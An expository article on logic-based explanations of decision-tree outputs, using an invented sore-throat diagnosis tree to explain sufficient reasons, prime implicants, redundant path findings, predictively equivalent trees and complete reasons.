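# Sufficient and necessary reasons for a decision tree's diagnosis

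## How does a decision tree reach a diagnosis, and what is there to explain?

A decision tree sorts cases into categories by testing one feature at a time. Doctors know such trees as flowcharts. In machine learning, a program builds the tree from records of past cases, and people then apply it to new ones. Trees are reputed to be the most understandable kind of machine-learning model because anyone can trace a case's path through one by hand. But the path doesn't fully explain why the case got its label. Since 2018, computer scientists in Los Angeles, Toulouse and Lens, among other places, have used logic to determine exactly why a tree gave a case its label (the answers are *sufficient reasons*) and why it did not give a different one (*necessary reasons*).

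### From root to leaf

A decision tree consists of nodes connected by branches. The top node is the root. Every node with branches below it tests one feature and has a branch for each possible answer. A node with no branches below it is a leaf, and it carries a class, which is a label the tree can output (here, a diagnosis). To classify a patient, we start at the root, follow the branch that matches the patient's value for the feature tested there, and repeat this at each node until we reach a leaf.

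The tree below sorts patients with a sore throat into strep (strep throat, a bacterial infection), flu and cold. It is invented for illustration and is not medical guidance. It uses four yes-or-no features: cough (C), swollen neck glands (G), white patches on the tonsils (W) and fever (F).

```
cough?
├─ yes → fever?
│        ├─ yes → flu
│        └─ no  → cold
└─ no  → swollen glands?
         ├─ yes → strep
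         └─ no  → white patches?
                  ├─ yes → strep
                  └─ no  → fever?
                           ├─ yes → flu
                           └─ no  → cold
```

Ana has no cough, but has swollen glands, white patches on her tonsils and a fever. She takes the "no" branch at the root, and because her glands are swollen, the tree reaches a diagnosis of strep after two tests, without checking her tonsils or temperature. Ben has the same symptoms except that his glands are not swollen, so he goes to one more node, which tests for white patches. He has them, so his diagnosis is also strep.

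A finding is a feature together with its value in one patient, such as "no cough". An instance is the full list of a patient's findings, one for each feature, including any that the tree doesn't test in that patient. Four yes-or-no features give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible instances, which the tree sorts into six leaves.

The reasoning below works only if every instance fits exactly one path from root to leaf and every path fits at least one instance. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) sets out these two conditions and points to published trees that break each one, including some from recent tree-learning software with paths that no possible case could follow. The sore-throat tree meets both conditions.

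The sore-throat tree was not learned from data, but a standard program could have learned it. Most such programs work greedily from the top down, as van der Linden, Vos and colleagues explain in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024). The program receives records of past patients with known diagnoses. If the patients all have the same diagnosis, or the tree has reached its size limit, the program makes a leaf with the most common diagnosis. Otherwise it picks the feature that best separates the diagnoses, splits the patients by their answers and repeats the procedure on each group. Gini impurity is a common measure of how mixed the diagnoses in a group are. It is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of the classes, which is 0 for a group with a single diagnosis, so the best split is the one with the lowest average impurity. Suppose the data hold sixteen patients, one for each possible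 instance, with the diagnoses that the tree above would give them (six strep, five flu, five cold). The impurity of the whole group is 0.66. Splitting on cough lowers the average to 0.45, splitting on fever to 0.47, and splitting on glands or white patches to 0.64, so the program puts cough at the root. Repeating the procedure reproduces the whole tree, except that glands and white patches tie for the place below "no cough", and the program has to break the tie.

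The first algorithm of this family dates from 1963, and *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) still lists two greedy programs from the 1980s and 1990s, CART and C4.5, among the most prominent and frequently used. The best first split may not lead to the best tree, so a greedy program can miss it. But finding the best tree of a given size is NP-hard, so every known method can take impractically long on some inputs. Van der Linden and colleagues found that, on 109 real datasets, trees from exact optimization were on average smaller and more accurate than greedy ones. The logic of explanation applies to the finished tree, whichever program built it.

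### The tree as three formulas

To reason about a tree exactly, it helps to forget the drawing and keep only what the tree does: which instances get which diagnosis. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, does this with class formulas, one logical formula per class, which is true of exactly the instances in that class. Reading them off a tree is mechanical. For each path that ends in the class, join the findings on the path with AND; then join the paths with OR. Two paths lead to strep, so the strep formula starts out as

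(no cough AND swollen glands) OR (no cough AND no swollen glands AND white patches).

The "no swollen glands" in the second bracket does no work, because a patient with swollen glands and no cough already satisfies the first bracket. Dropping it and tidying up gives a shorter formula, and the same treatment works for the other two diagnoses:

- strep = no cough AND (swollen glands OR white patches)
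- flu = fever AND (cough OR (no swollen glands AND no white patches))
- cold = no fever AND (cough OR (no swollen glands AND no white patches))

In the research papers' notation, the strep formula is ¬C ∧ (G ∨ W). Darwiche requires class formulas to be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, which means every instance satisfies exactly one of them. Here strep covers six of the sixteen instances, and flu and cold cover five each.

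One can also build the strep formula from the leaves that carry some *other* diagnosis. A patient gets strep exactly when she misses every path to flu and every path to cold. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, use this construction for trees with two classes: negate each path to the opposite class and join the results with AND. In the sore-throat tree four paths lead away from strep. To miss the two that begin with a cough, the patient must have no cough. To miss the other two, given that she has no cough, she must have swollen glands or white patches. The result is the same formula, but now it reads as a list of requirements, whereas the first construction produced a list of alternatives, each enough for strep by itself. Either conversion takes time proportional to the size of the tree. (The tidying afterwards can take much longer in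 large trees.)

Formulas also leave out the order of the tests, which the drawing adds. If the program had broken the tie between glands and white patches the other way, the tree would test white patches first after "no cough", and Ben would reach strep in two steps, with no mention of his glands. Both trees give every patient the same diagnosis. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, call such trees predictively equivalent and show that they are very common. On COMPAS, a dataset about whether people were arrested within two years of leaving prison, they collected all the trees that scored close to the best one. On average, they found about 12,800 trees but only about 2,100 different ways of classifying people.

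The order of the tests also matters in practice when a value is missing. If nobody has felt Ben's neck, a clerk who follows the original drawing gets stuck at the glands node. The formula still gives a result, because Ben has no cough and has white patches, so the answer is strep whatever his glands are like. McTavish and colleagues proved that their simplified formulas return a prediction whenever the known values determine what the tree would output. I think the main argument for using formulas in explanation is that two trees that always agree should not yield different reasons for the same diagnosis merely because they run their tests in a different order.

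### The logical vocabulary

Six words from logic recur in the literature on these explanations. The examples in the table all use the strep formula, no cough AND (swollen glands OR white patches).

| Word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | a statement about the value of one feature | no cough |
| Term | literals with AND between them, at most one per feature | no cough AND fever |
| Clause | literals with OR between them, at most one per feature | cough OR fever |
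| Implicant | a term that guarantees the formula | no cough AND no swollen glands AND white patches |
| Implicate | a clause that the formula guarantees | swollen glands OR white patches OR fever |
| Prime | said of an implicant or implicate from which no literal can go without breaking the guarantee | prime implicant: no cough AND white patches; prime implicate: swollen glands OR white patches |

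A single literal counts as a term and also as a clause, which looks like pedantry but turns out to be convenient.

An *implicant* of the strep diagnosis is a sufficient condition for it, so any patient who satisfies the implicant is diagnosed with strep. An *implicate* is a necessary condition, which every patient diagnosed with strep satisfies.

The implicant in the table is Ben's path through the tree. It is not prime, because "no cough AND white patches" guarantees strep even without "no swollen glands". Neither of the two remaining conditions can be dropped. Without "no cough", the term would cover coughing patients with white patches, whom the tree diagnoses with flu or a cold. Without "white patches", it would cover patients who have no cough and no other sign of strep.

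The implicate in the table is true of every strep patient, but it can be made stronger. Dropping "fever" gives "swollen glands OR white patches", which is still true of all of them. "White patches" can't be dropped as well, because the tree's diagnosis for Ben is strep and his glands are not swollen. The strep formula has two prime implicants ("no cough AND swollen glands", "no cough AND white patches") and two prime implicates ("no cough", "swollen glands OR white patches").

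*Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) cites 1950s papers by the philosopher W. V. Quine and the engineer Edward McCluskey for prime implicants. McTavish and colleagues still simplify their trees with a version of the Quine–McCluskey procedure. Using prime implicants to explain classifiers' decisions is much more recent, as Darwiche and Hirth note in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020).

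### Why strep, and why not flu?

Suppose Ana asks why the tree diagnosed her with strep. The obvious reply is to list the findings it tested on the way from the root to her leaf, which are no cough and swollen glands. This list is her path explanation. It is correct in the sense that everyone with those findings gets the same diagnosis. Izza and colleagues note that the habit of treating paths as explanations accounts for much of decision trees' reputation for being interpretable.

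Ben's path explanation is odder: no cough, no swollen glands, white patches. The absence of swollen glands doesn't support a strep diagnosis in this tree. It is listed only because of where the glands node sits, but a doctor might well wonder why it should count towards strep. The confusion is mild with three findings but could be serious in a long path. Izza and colleagues warn that superfluous findings may keep a physician from focusing on the symptoms crucial to the diagnosis.

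Ana might also ask why the tree did not diagnose flu, which she expected because she has a fever. The tree always diagnoses strep in a patient with swollen glands and no cough, but telling her this leaves her to work out what would have had to be different. If she had a cough and everything else were the same, the tree would have diagnosed flu. It would also have diagnosed flu if she had neither swollen glands nor white patches. For it to diagnose a cold, she would need to have a cough and no fever.

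Audemard and colleagues separate the two requests in the same way, as "Why?" and "Why not?", as do Ji and Darwiche (2023) in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*. An answer to "Why?" lists findings that guarantee the diagnosis, and an answer to "Why not?" lists findings that would change the diagnosis if they were different.

### The tree's decision and the patient's illness

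All of these answers are about the tree, and they don't establish whether Ana has a streptococcal infection. The evidence that she does is much weaker than the tree's unqualified diagnosis of "strep" suggests.

Ana's four findings are the ones in the Centor score, which doctors have used since 1981 to estimate the likelihood of strep in adults with a sore throat. The score gives one point each for fever, absence of cough, swollen glands at the front of the neck, and swelling or white patches on the tonsils. *Clinical Screening Tools to Diagnose Group A Streptococcal Pharyngotonsillitis in Primary Care*, a review of such scores, reports a 38% to 64% chance of strep for patients with four points, like Ana, and about 10% to 28% for patients with three, like Ben. So Ben probably does not have strep. The explanation of his diagnosis is still exact, because this tree outputs strep whenever a patient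 has white patches and no cough.

A finding can also be evidence of the illness without affecting the tree's diagnosis. Fever does not appear in the strep formula, so it makes no difference to whether the tree outputs strep, but in real patients it is some evidence of strep. *Predicting streptococcal pharyngitis in adults in primary care*, a systematic review, puts the likelihood ratio of fever at 1.65, meaning that fever is 1.65 times as common among patients with strep as among those without it. White patches or other exudate on the tonsils have the highest ratio, 2.20, but even they raise the probability of strep by only 15% to 20%.

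Readers can also mistake the answer to a "Why not?" question for a claim about cause and effect. If Ana had been coughing, the tree would have diagnosed flu. But if she starts coughing tomorrow, only the tree's output will change, and any bacteria in her throat will still be there.

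## Why was this diagnosis given?

An answer to Ana's "Why strep?" should list findings that guarantee the diagnosis by themselves. Her four findings together guarantee it, because they fit only one of the sixteen instances, but they include her fever, which makes no difference to whether the tree outputs strep. A sufficient reason leaves out such findings. It is a minimal set of the patient's findings that guarantees the diagnosis whatever the other findings are. Minimal means that the guarantee fails if any finding in the set is left out.

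In symbols, let κ(x) be the diagnosis that the tree gives to instance x, and let v be the patient's own instance. A set S of features guarantees the patient's diagnosis if

κ(x) = κ(v) for every instance x that has the same values as v for all the features in S.

A set of findings S is a sufficient reason if it guarantees the diagnosis and no smaller set inside S does. To check the second condition, we just need to test the sets made by leaving a single finding out of S. Adding findings to a set only narrows the group of patients who fit it, so it can't break a guarantee. If any smaller set inside S guaranteed the diagnosis, then S minus some single finding would too.

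Ana's diagnosis has two sufficient reasons, {no cough, swollen glands} and {no cough, white patches}, which are the prime implicants of the strep formula. Ben's diagnosis has only the second. In general, a patient's sufficient reasons are those prime implicants of the diagnosis's formula that the patient satisfies.

Shih, Choi and Darwiche introduced this idea in 2018 for classifiers built from Bayesian networks (graphs of probabilistic dependencies). They called it a PI-explanation, where PI stands for "prime implicant". In 2019 Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva called it an abductive explanation. In logic, abduction is the search for assumptions that would entail an observation, given a theory. Here the theory is the classifier, the observation is its output and the assumptions are the patient's findings. Darwiche and Hirth chose "sufficient reason" in 2020. Usage still varies. In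 *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025), Marques-Silva and Ignatiev apply "sufficient reason" to any set of findings that guarantees the class, even if some of them are superfluous.

Every diagnosis has at least one sufficient reason. To see this, start with the patient's full list of findings, which guarantees the diagnosis. If the list is not minimal, take out a finding that it can do without, and look again. The list is finite, so this has to stop, and it can only stop at a minimal set. (In a tree that gave everybody the same diagnosis, it would stop at the empty set, which is the right answer, since nothing about the patient mattered.)

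Two patients who share a sufficient reason must also share a diagnosis. The set {no cough, white patches} is a sufficient reason for Ana's diagnosis, so everyone with those two findings, including Ben, gets the same diagnosis. A clinic that explains its decisions with sufficient reasons will therefore never give the same explanation for a strep diagnosis and a flu diagnosis, whereas it could give a looser explanation, such as "because of your fever", for both. Patients who share a diagnosis don't always share a sufficient reason, though. A patient with swollen glands but no cough and no white patches also gets a strep diagnosis, and her only sufficient reason is {no cough, swollen glands}, which is not one of Ben's.

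### Dropping findings one at a time

The existence proof already provides most of an algorithm, but it needs a quick way to check whether a set still guarantees the diagnosis. Checking every instance is slow because the number of instances doubles with each yes-or-no feature. Walking down the tree from the root is much faster. The walk follows the patient's branch at nodes that test a feature in the set, and every branch at other nodes. If all the leaves it reaches carry the patient's diagnosis, the set guarantees that diagnosis. Otherwise, some possible patient has every finding in the set but gets a different diagnosis.

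The greedy algorithm that Izza and colleagues describe runs this check once for each finding. It drops the finding, looks for a leaf with another diagnosis that has come within reach, and restores the finding if there is one. For Ana, suppose it tries her findings in the order white patches, fever, swollen glands, no cough:

| Finding dropped | Findings left | Diagnoses within reach | What happens |
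|---|---|---|---|
| white patches | no cough, swollen glands, fever | strep | stays out |
| fever | no cough, swollen glands | strep | stays out |
| swollen glands | no cough | strep, flu, cold | goes back in |
| no cough | swollen glands | strep, flu, cold | goes back in |

The result is {no cough, swollen glands}. Suppose the algorithm instead tries dropping swollen glands first. The walk then takes both branches at the glands node. One ends at a strep leaf, and the other goes to the white-patches node, where Ana's white patches also lead to strep. So the algorithm leaves out swollen glands, and fever too. If it also dropped white patches, only "no cough" would remain and the walk could reach flu and cold, so it puts white patches back. It puts "no cough" back as before, and the result is {no cough, white patches}.

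The algorithm needs only one pass because any finding it had to restore when the set was large is one it would have to restore again later, when the set is smaller and the guarantee is harder to keep. It walks the tree once per feature, so its running time is at most proportional to the number of features times the size of the tree. Izza and colleagues also translated the task into Horn clauses, a restricted kind of logical formula that solvers can process quickly, and this version was faster on about two thirds of their test trees. Both versions took about a tenth of a second or less, on average, to find a reason for one instance on each of the 30 datasets with listed times.

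The algorithm's answer is guaranteed to be minimal only if every path in the tree fits at least one instance. Suppose a path required the patient to be under 30 at one node and over 50 at a later one. With age dropped from the set, the walk would follow both branches at each of these nodes and arrive at a leaf that no patient can reach. The algorithm might then restore an unnecessary finding, though its answer would still guarantee the diagnosis. A program can remove such paths beforehand in time proportional to the size of the tree.

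The order in which the algorithm tries to remove findings works as a preference, because it is more likely to remove those it tries early. It will produce any given sufficient reason if it first tries all the findings outside that reason. If a clinic doesn't trust its trainees to judge swollen glands, it can put glands first, and Ana's explanation will then rely on her white patches.

The greedy algorithm is not guaranteed to return a shortest reason. For example, the tree diagnoses flu in a patient with a cough and a fever but neither swollen glands nor white patches. One sufficient reason is {cough, fever}. Another is {fever, no swollen glands, no white patches}, which is longer but still minimal, because the tree could diagnose strep or a cold if any of the three were dropped. The algorithm can return either. Finding a shortest reason is NP-hard, and a single decision can have exponentially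 many reasons.

### Isn't the path already the explanation?

All this may look unnecessary for a decision tree, since anyone can read the path. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) traces that view back at least to the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote in 2001 that "on interpretability, trees rate an A+".

A path guarantees its diagnosis, but it may not be minimal, as Ben's path showed. Four paths in the tree end in flu or a cold. Two require a cough, which Ben doesn't have, and the other two require no white patches, but he has some. This rules out all four whether or not his glands are swollen, so "no swollen glands" is redundant.

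The two paths that reach the bottom of the tree also contain a redundant finding. A patient with no cough, no swollen glands, no white patches and a fever gets a flu diagnosis, but the tree would also output flu if she had a cough. So "no cough" is redundant on her path, and also on the neighbouring path to a cold. In total, three of the six paths contain a redundant finding, and four of the sixteen possible instances follow one of those three.

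Izza and colleagues devised a test for redundancy that takes time proportional to the size of the tree. It works from the bottom of the path upwards. At each node it sets that feature free and searches the branches that leave the path there for a leaf with another class that the remaining findings don't block. If there is none, the finding is redundant. It never has to examine the same node twice. (If a path tests one feature several times, the test has to clear all of those nodes before it can declare the feature redundant.)

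Ana's path, {no cough, swollen glands}, passes this test and is one of her two sufficient reasons. But it is a poor explanation by itself because it leaves out her white patches. Suppose a second doctor decides that her glands are not swollen. Judging by the path alone, the strep diagnosis has lost one of its two supporting findings. The tree would still output strep, though, because her other sufficient reason still holds. A path may not contain all of a patient's sufficient reasons, and the missing ones may matter when a finding is in doubt.

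A sufficient reason can include features that the tree never tested for the patient. The flu patient with a cough and a fever follows a path that tests only those two features, but her longer reason, {fever, no swollen glands, no white patches}, includes two others. Izza and colleagues call such reasons path-unrestricted. They call a reason path-restricted if it uses only findings on the path. The greedy algorithm finds only path-restricted reasons if it starts from the findings on the path instead of the full list.

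In their 2022 paper, Izza and colleagues consider only path-restricted reasons. They argue that patients who follow a path may not share a reason from outside it, so such a reason offers little insight into why those patients get their class. This is sensible for explaining a leaf, but Ana wants an explanation of her own diagnosis, and her white patches are as much a part of her case as her glands.

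### Why better trees don't solve the problem

Some decisions can't be represented by any tree without redundant findings, as a short proof in Izza and colleagues' 2022 paper shows. Suppose a tree refers a patient to hospital if she has at least one of ten warning signs, and otherwise sends her home. If she has the sign tested at the root, the tree can stop and output "hospital". If she doesn't, the tree must check whether she has any of the other nine, which is the same problem with one sign fewer. The tree must therefore be a chain of ten nodes, whatever the order of the signs. If a patient's only warning sign is the last one in the chain, her path contains ten findings, nine of them absences, but her sufficient reason is just the sign she has. With a hundred signs, the path would contain a hundred findings and the reason would still contain one.

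This holds for every tree that makes these referrals correctly and has no unnecessary tests, including the smallest possible one. The 2020 paper gives a similar example in which features come in pairs and the class is "yes" if both features in at least one pair are present. Given the complete data, standard learning programs produce a tree with a path that tests every feature, although two findings are enough to guarantee the outcome.

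Izza and colleagues also worked out that a tree has no redundant paths only if every path is a prime implicant of its class. Two paths in a tree can never fit the same patient, so each class must split into prime implicants that don't overlap. The researchers expect this to be very rare in practice, and the sore-throat example suggests why. Suppose a tree gave the same diagnoses as the original but had no redundant paths. Ben's path would have to be {no cough, white patches}, his only sufficient reason. A patient with swollen glands but no cough or white patches would have to follow the path {no cough, swollen glands}, also their only sufficient reason. But Ana fits both paths, and a tree can send her down only one of them. Every tree that makes these diagnoses therefore has a redundant path for some patient, though which patient depends on the tree's design.

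### How common redundant findings are

To find out how often this happens in trees learned from real data, Izza and colleagues ran two tree-learning programs on public datasets (80 according to the 2020 paper, 67 according to the 2022 paper, with the same averages in both). The first, Interpretable AI (IAI), is designed to build trees that people can understand, and the researchers limited it to six tests per path. The second, Incremental Tree Induction (ITI), is older and prunes its trees, but they can still be very deep. The table compares the averages for both programs' trees with the sore-throat tree.

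| | IAI trees | ITI trees | Sore-throat tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths with at least one redundant finding | 32.1% | 46.9% | 50% |
| Possible instances that follow such a path | 20.1% | 37.7% | 25% |

Redundancy varied widely around these averages. On one heart-disease dataset, ITI produced a tree with eight paths, seven of them redundant, and on average about a third of the findings on those seven paths were unnecessary. On a dataset of heart scans called *spect*, the redundant paths in the ITI tree covered 98% of all possible instances. By contrast, the IAI tree for a dataset of handwritten digits had 61 paths, none of them redundant.

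The 98% in the second row of the table is a share of possible instances, not of patients, and many possible combinations of findings are rare or unknown in real patients. Short paths also have few findings to remove. In the IAI trees that the 2020 paper lists, between 17% and 45% of the findings on a redundant path were redundant on average. With at most six tests per path, that usually means one or two findings.

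In a deep tree, a sufficient reason can be much shorter than the path. ITI built a tree from thyroid disease data with a path of 40 tests, but the sufficient reasons within that path had five or six findings. Few people reading the whole path would notice which findings mattered. Part of the reduction may come from counting each feature once, since the deeper ITI trees often test the same feature several times along a path.

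Recent programs that search for provably optimal trees don't remove the problem either. Some of them look for *sparse* trees by penalizing every extra leaf and keeping only those that improve accuracy enough to outweigh the penalty. Izza and colleagues checked sparse trees that the programs' developers had published as examples, and found that 55% to 75% of the paths were redundant. One of these trees classifies finished games of tic-tac-toe. Its longest path tests five squares and finds an X in the two right-hand corners and no X in the other three squares. The two corners alone guarantee the class, so the other three tests, 60% of the path, are redundant. Izza and colleagues also list 24 trees from textbooks, surveys and research articles, some of them decades old. The sample isn't random, but every tree in it has at least one redundant path.

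One of the 24 is a medical tree. In *MediBoost*, Valdes, Luna and colleagues (2016) presented a method for building trees by boosting, in which each new test concentrates on the cases that earlier tests got wrong. Their trees had a lower error rate than standard decision trees on 11 of 13 medical classification problems. The researchers wanted a single tree, instead of a more accurate combination of hundreds of trees, so that physicians could see why it makes a prediction and accept or override it. They write that people in medicine consider a classifier interpretable if a conjunction of if-then rules can explain its output.

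Izza and colleagues examined a tree for breast-cancer data and found that 13 of its 20 paths are redundant. These 13 paths cover 63% of the possible instances, and on average a third of the findings on the redundant paths are unnecessary. They also cite the tree as having paths that no patient could follow, even though Valdes and colleagues describe a step in their method to eliminate impossible paths.

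The redundancy matters most when a physician disagrees with the tree, which is the situation Valdes and colleagues had in mind. She will look for findings on the path that could be wrong or misleading. If a third of them have no bearing on the outcome, she may recheck a measurement that could not have changed it. A sufficient reason is also a conjunction of conditions, so it meets the same standard of interpretability. Every finding in it is worth rechecking, at least in the sense that the other findings wouldn't guarantee the diagnosis without it.

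Izza and colleagues go further and conclude that if interpretability means succinct explanations, decision trees should not count as interpretable. This conclusion depends on that definition, because they measured the length of explanations and not whether anyone understood them. A person can still follow a six-step path with one superfluous step. I find their other conclusion more persuasive, that the real advantage of decision trees is that a program can quickly compute rigorous explanations from them. On a laptop, IAI took 70 seconds on average to learn a tree, and identifying the redundant findings in it took 0.06 seconds.

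### Trees that always agree

Another problem with paths is that predictively equivalent trees may send the same patient down different paths to her diagnosis. In the version of the sore-throat tree that tests white patches before glands, Ana's path is {no cough, white patches} instead of {no cough, swollen glands}. Ben's path loses its redundant finding, but the path of the patient who has swollen glands and no white patches gains one, "no white patches".

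The same thing happens with datasets other than COMPAS. McTavish and colleagues found roughly five near-best trees for each different way of classifying the cases in the Wisconsin breast-cancer dataset, and about twelve in a dataset on shopping coupons. They note that most optimization programs choose one of the equivalent trees arbitrarily. If the clinic explains each diagnosis by its path through the tree, that arbitrary choice determines which explanation patients hear.

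One common measure of a feature's importance adds up how much the tests on that feature reduce Gini impurity. McTavish and colleagues show that this measure can rank the same two features differently in two equivalent trees. Their simplified class formulas avoid the problem. Every term in such a formula is free of redundant findings, so any term that the patient satisfies can serve as an explanation. But because the formulas are minimal, they may leave out some sufficient reasons. McTavish and colleagues give an example of a tree with three sufficient conditions for a positive output. Its minimal formula contains only two, because the third covers no cases that the other two miss. Finding all the sufficient reasons requires the Blake canonical form, a longer formula that lists every prime implicant.

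Marques-Silva and Ignatiev object that minimizing a formula is computationally very hard. The standard method first generates all the prime implicants, and there can be exponentially many even for a modest tree. They built a family of trees to demonstrate this. The software that McTavish and colleagues had used took about 46 minutes on a tree with 39 nodes, and they stopped it after more than 40 hours on one with 45. They also point out that a class may have several different minimal formulas of the same size. Comparing minimal formulas is then a reliable test of equivalence only if the software always picks the same one. McTavish and colleagues require this, but it is hard to guarantee formally.

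Marques-Silva and Ignatiev argue that none of this work is necessary, because one can compare the trees directly. Their method pairs each path in one tree with each path in the other that ends in a different diagnosis, and checks whether any patient could fit both. Such a patient would get different diagnoses from the two trees, so the trees are equivalent if no pair allows one. The two sore-throat trees have 24 such pairs, and every pair contains a contradiction, such as "swollen glands" on one path and "no swollen glands" on the other. On a tree with 1,203 nodes from the same difficult family, this comparison took 3.7 seconds, and finding one sufficient reason took 1.7 seconds. The test trees were worst cases by design, and McTavish and colleagues' method is efficient when trees have few leaves, as theirs did. But to explain a single patient's diagnosis, the greedy algorithm gives the same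 kind of irredundant answer without the formula.

Duplicates are a problem for both single trees and ensembles, in which many trees vote on the outcome. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (2026) addresses the problem in ensembles and notes that some researchers had been working around it by grouping trees that behave alike on the observed data.

A path is still useful because, unlike a sufficient reason, it records the procedure that was actually followed. McTavish and colleagues observe that a tree specifies both a classifier and a particular way of evaluating it. Ben's path shows that the nurse felt his neck because he had no cough and the tree's next test was for swollen glands. If the next test were an expensive scan, the order would matter to whoever pays for it. An auditor also needs to see the steps to check that staff applied the tree correctly.

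But the path reliably explains only why the nurse felt Ben's neck, not why the tree's output was strep. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev proved that predictively equivalent trees have the same sufficient reasons. This follows almost directly from the definition, since whether a set of findings guarantees a diagnosis depends only on the diagnosis each instance gets, and equivalent trees agree on every instance. So Ana's reasons are {no cough, swollen glands} and {no cough, white patches} in both versions of the sore-throat tree, although her path contains a different one in each version. Conversely, two classifiers with the same sufficient reasons for every class always agree.

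This is also the main argument against explaining a patient's diagnosis only with reasons from her path. Such a reason contains no unnecessary findings, but the order of the tests still determines which reasons can be given. Ana's explanation would cite her glands with one tree and her white patches with the other, and she wouldn't learn from either that the tree had a second, equally good reason for the diagnosis.

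In some flowcharts the order of the tests is deliberate. A hospital may want staff to rule out the most dangerous condition first, or to do the cheap tests before the painful ones. The path then contains information that the sufficient reasons lack, so it makes sense to show both the path, which records what was done, and the reasons, which explain the diagnosis.

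## What is the complete reason for a diagnosis?

Ana's strep diagnosis has two sufficient reasons, and an explanation that gives only one of them leaves out the other. The obvious remedy is to join them with OR. Darwiche and Hirth call the result the complete reason for the decision. It is true of a patient if at least one of the sufficient reasons holds for her. Ana's complete reason is

(no cough AND swollen glands) OR (no cough AND white patches),

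which simplifies to

no cough AND (swollen glands OR white patches).

Ben's diagnosis has only one sufficient reason, so his complete reason is "no cough AND white patches".

The simplified formula makes clear that swollen glands and white patches can stand in for each other in Ana's case, whereas nothing can stand in for the absence of a cough. Neither sufficient reason shows this by itself. The complete reason also gives an exact meaning to "even if" statements. By Darwiche and Hirth's definition, a decision would stick "even if" some findings were reversed, "because" of certain others, if those others form the complete reason after the change. So the tree would diagnose strep in Ana even if her glands were not swollen, because she has no cough and has white patches. (With that one change she would have exactly Ben's findings, and this is his complete reason.)

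### Recovering the sufficient reasons

Joining terms with OR can create new prime implicants that are not on the original list. The two paths to strep are an example:

(no cough AND swollen glands) OR (no cough AND no swollen glands AND white patches).

"No cough AND white patches" is a prime implicant of this formula, but neither path consists of those two findings. A patient who has both fits one path if her glands are swollen and the other if they are not. Logicians call deriving such a term from two others *consensus*. It requires one of the two terms to contain a finding and the other to contain the opposite finding.

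Consensus can't add anything to a complete reason, because every sufficient reason for Ana's diagnosis consists of her own findings, and she can't have both swollen and normal glands. Darwiche and Hirth use this observation to prove that the prime implicants of the complete reason are exactly the sufficient reasons.

A direct argument also shows this. If a term T guarantees Ana's complete reason, then the complete reason is true of every patient who satisfies T, including one who is Ana's opposite in every feature that T leaves open. That patient has all the findings in at least one of Ana's sufficient reasons. Any finding she shares with Ana must be in T, so T contains that whole sufficient reason. Every term that guarantees the complete reason therefore contains a sufficient reason, and the prime ones contain nothing else. A program can recover every sufficient reason from the complete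 reason without going back to the tree.

### Necessary and sufficient for what?

Darwiche and Hirth describe the complete reason as a necessary and sufficient condition for explaining the decision. It is sufficient because everyone who satisfies it gets the diagnosis. Ben's complete reason is necessary for explaining *his* diagnosis, in the sense that any looser or tighter condition would explain it less well. Other patients can get a strep diagnosis without satisfying it, such as a patient with swollen glands, no cough and no white patches.

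If we loosened Ben's complete reason to "no cough AND (swollen glands OR white patches)", it would still guarantee strep, but it would include swollen glands, which can't be part of why Ben got the diagnosis because he doesn't have them. If we tightened Ana's to "no cough AND swollen glands", it would also guarantee strep, but it would leave out her white patches, which would have been enough in place of her swollen glands.

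Darwiche later turned this into a definition. The complete reason is the weakest formula that guarantees the class and consists only of the patient's own findings, joined with AND and OR. (A weaker formula is true of more patients.) Without the restriction to the patient's own findings, the weakest formula that guarantees strep would be the strep formula itself, which is the same for every strep patient and so explains nothing about any one of them. Ana's complete reason equals the strep formula because she has every finding in it, but Ben's does not.

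A list of findings can't always be both necessary and sufficient. The only finding in both of Ana's sufficient reasons is "no cough", which doesn't guarantee strep. Any list that does guarantee it must include swollen glands or white patches, but she would still be diagnosed with strep without one of them if she had the other. Her complete reason therefore has to be a formula with an OR. Ben's case is simpler because he has only one sufficient reason. Darwiche and Hirth called a sole sufficient reason the "necessary reason", but Darwiche's later papers use that term for sets of findings that can change the decision.

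### Removing what the patient doesn't have

One can build the complete reason by finding all the sufficient reasons and joining them, but this is impractical if there are thousands. A better method starts from the class formula and uses universal literal quantification to remove the cases that depend on findings the patient doesn't have. *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2021) introduced this operation for yes-or-no features.

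Let φ be a class formula and ℓ a literal, such as "no swollen glands". Write φ|ℓ for the formula that results from φ if we take ℓ to be true, and φ|¬ℓ for the result if we take ℓ to be false. Then

∀ℓ·φ = (φ|ℓ) AND (ℓ OR φ|¬ℓ).

A patient who has the finding ℓ satisfies the new formula if she is in the class. A patient who has the opposite finding satisfies it only if she is in the class and would still be in it if she had ℓ instead. So the operation drops the members of the class whose membership depends on having the opposite of ℓ. Darwiche and Marquis call this a process of selection.

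Take Ben's finding "no swollen glands" and the strep formula, "no cough AND (swollen glands OR white patches)". If the finding is true, the formula reduces to "no cough AND white patches". If it is false, the formula reduces to "no cough". Putting these together gives

(no cough AND white patches) AND (no swollen glands OR no cough),

which simplifies to "no cough AND white patches". The strep formula covers six possible instances and the new one covers four. The two that drop out have swollen glands and no white patches, so their strep diagnosis depends on their glands. Quantifying Ben's other three findings changes nothing further, and the result is his complete reason. This works for any patient. Quantifying all of a patient's findings from the formula for her class, in any order, yields the complete reason.

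George Boole used universal quantification in 1854 to eliminate whole variables from a formula. Eliminating the cough variable, for example, amounts to quantifying both "cough" and "no cough". Quantifying single literals is more precise, and combining the two operations extends the complete reason to patients with missing values. Suppose nobody has looked at Ana's tonsils. Her other three findings still guarantee strep. To explain the diagnosis, we quantify those three findings and both possible values of the missing one, which leaves "no cough AND swollen glands".

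There is a shortcut if the class formula is a list of requirements, each with one or more alternatives. We cross out every alternative that the patient doesn't have. The strep formula has two requirements:

1. no cough
2. swollen glands OR white patches

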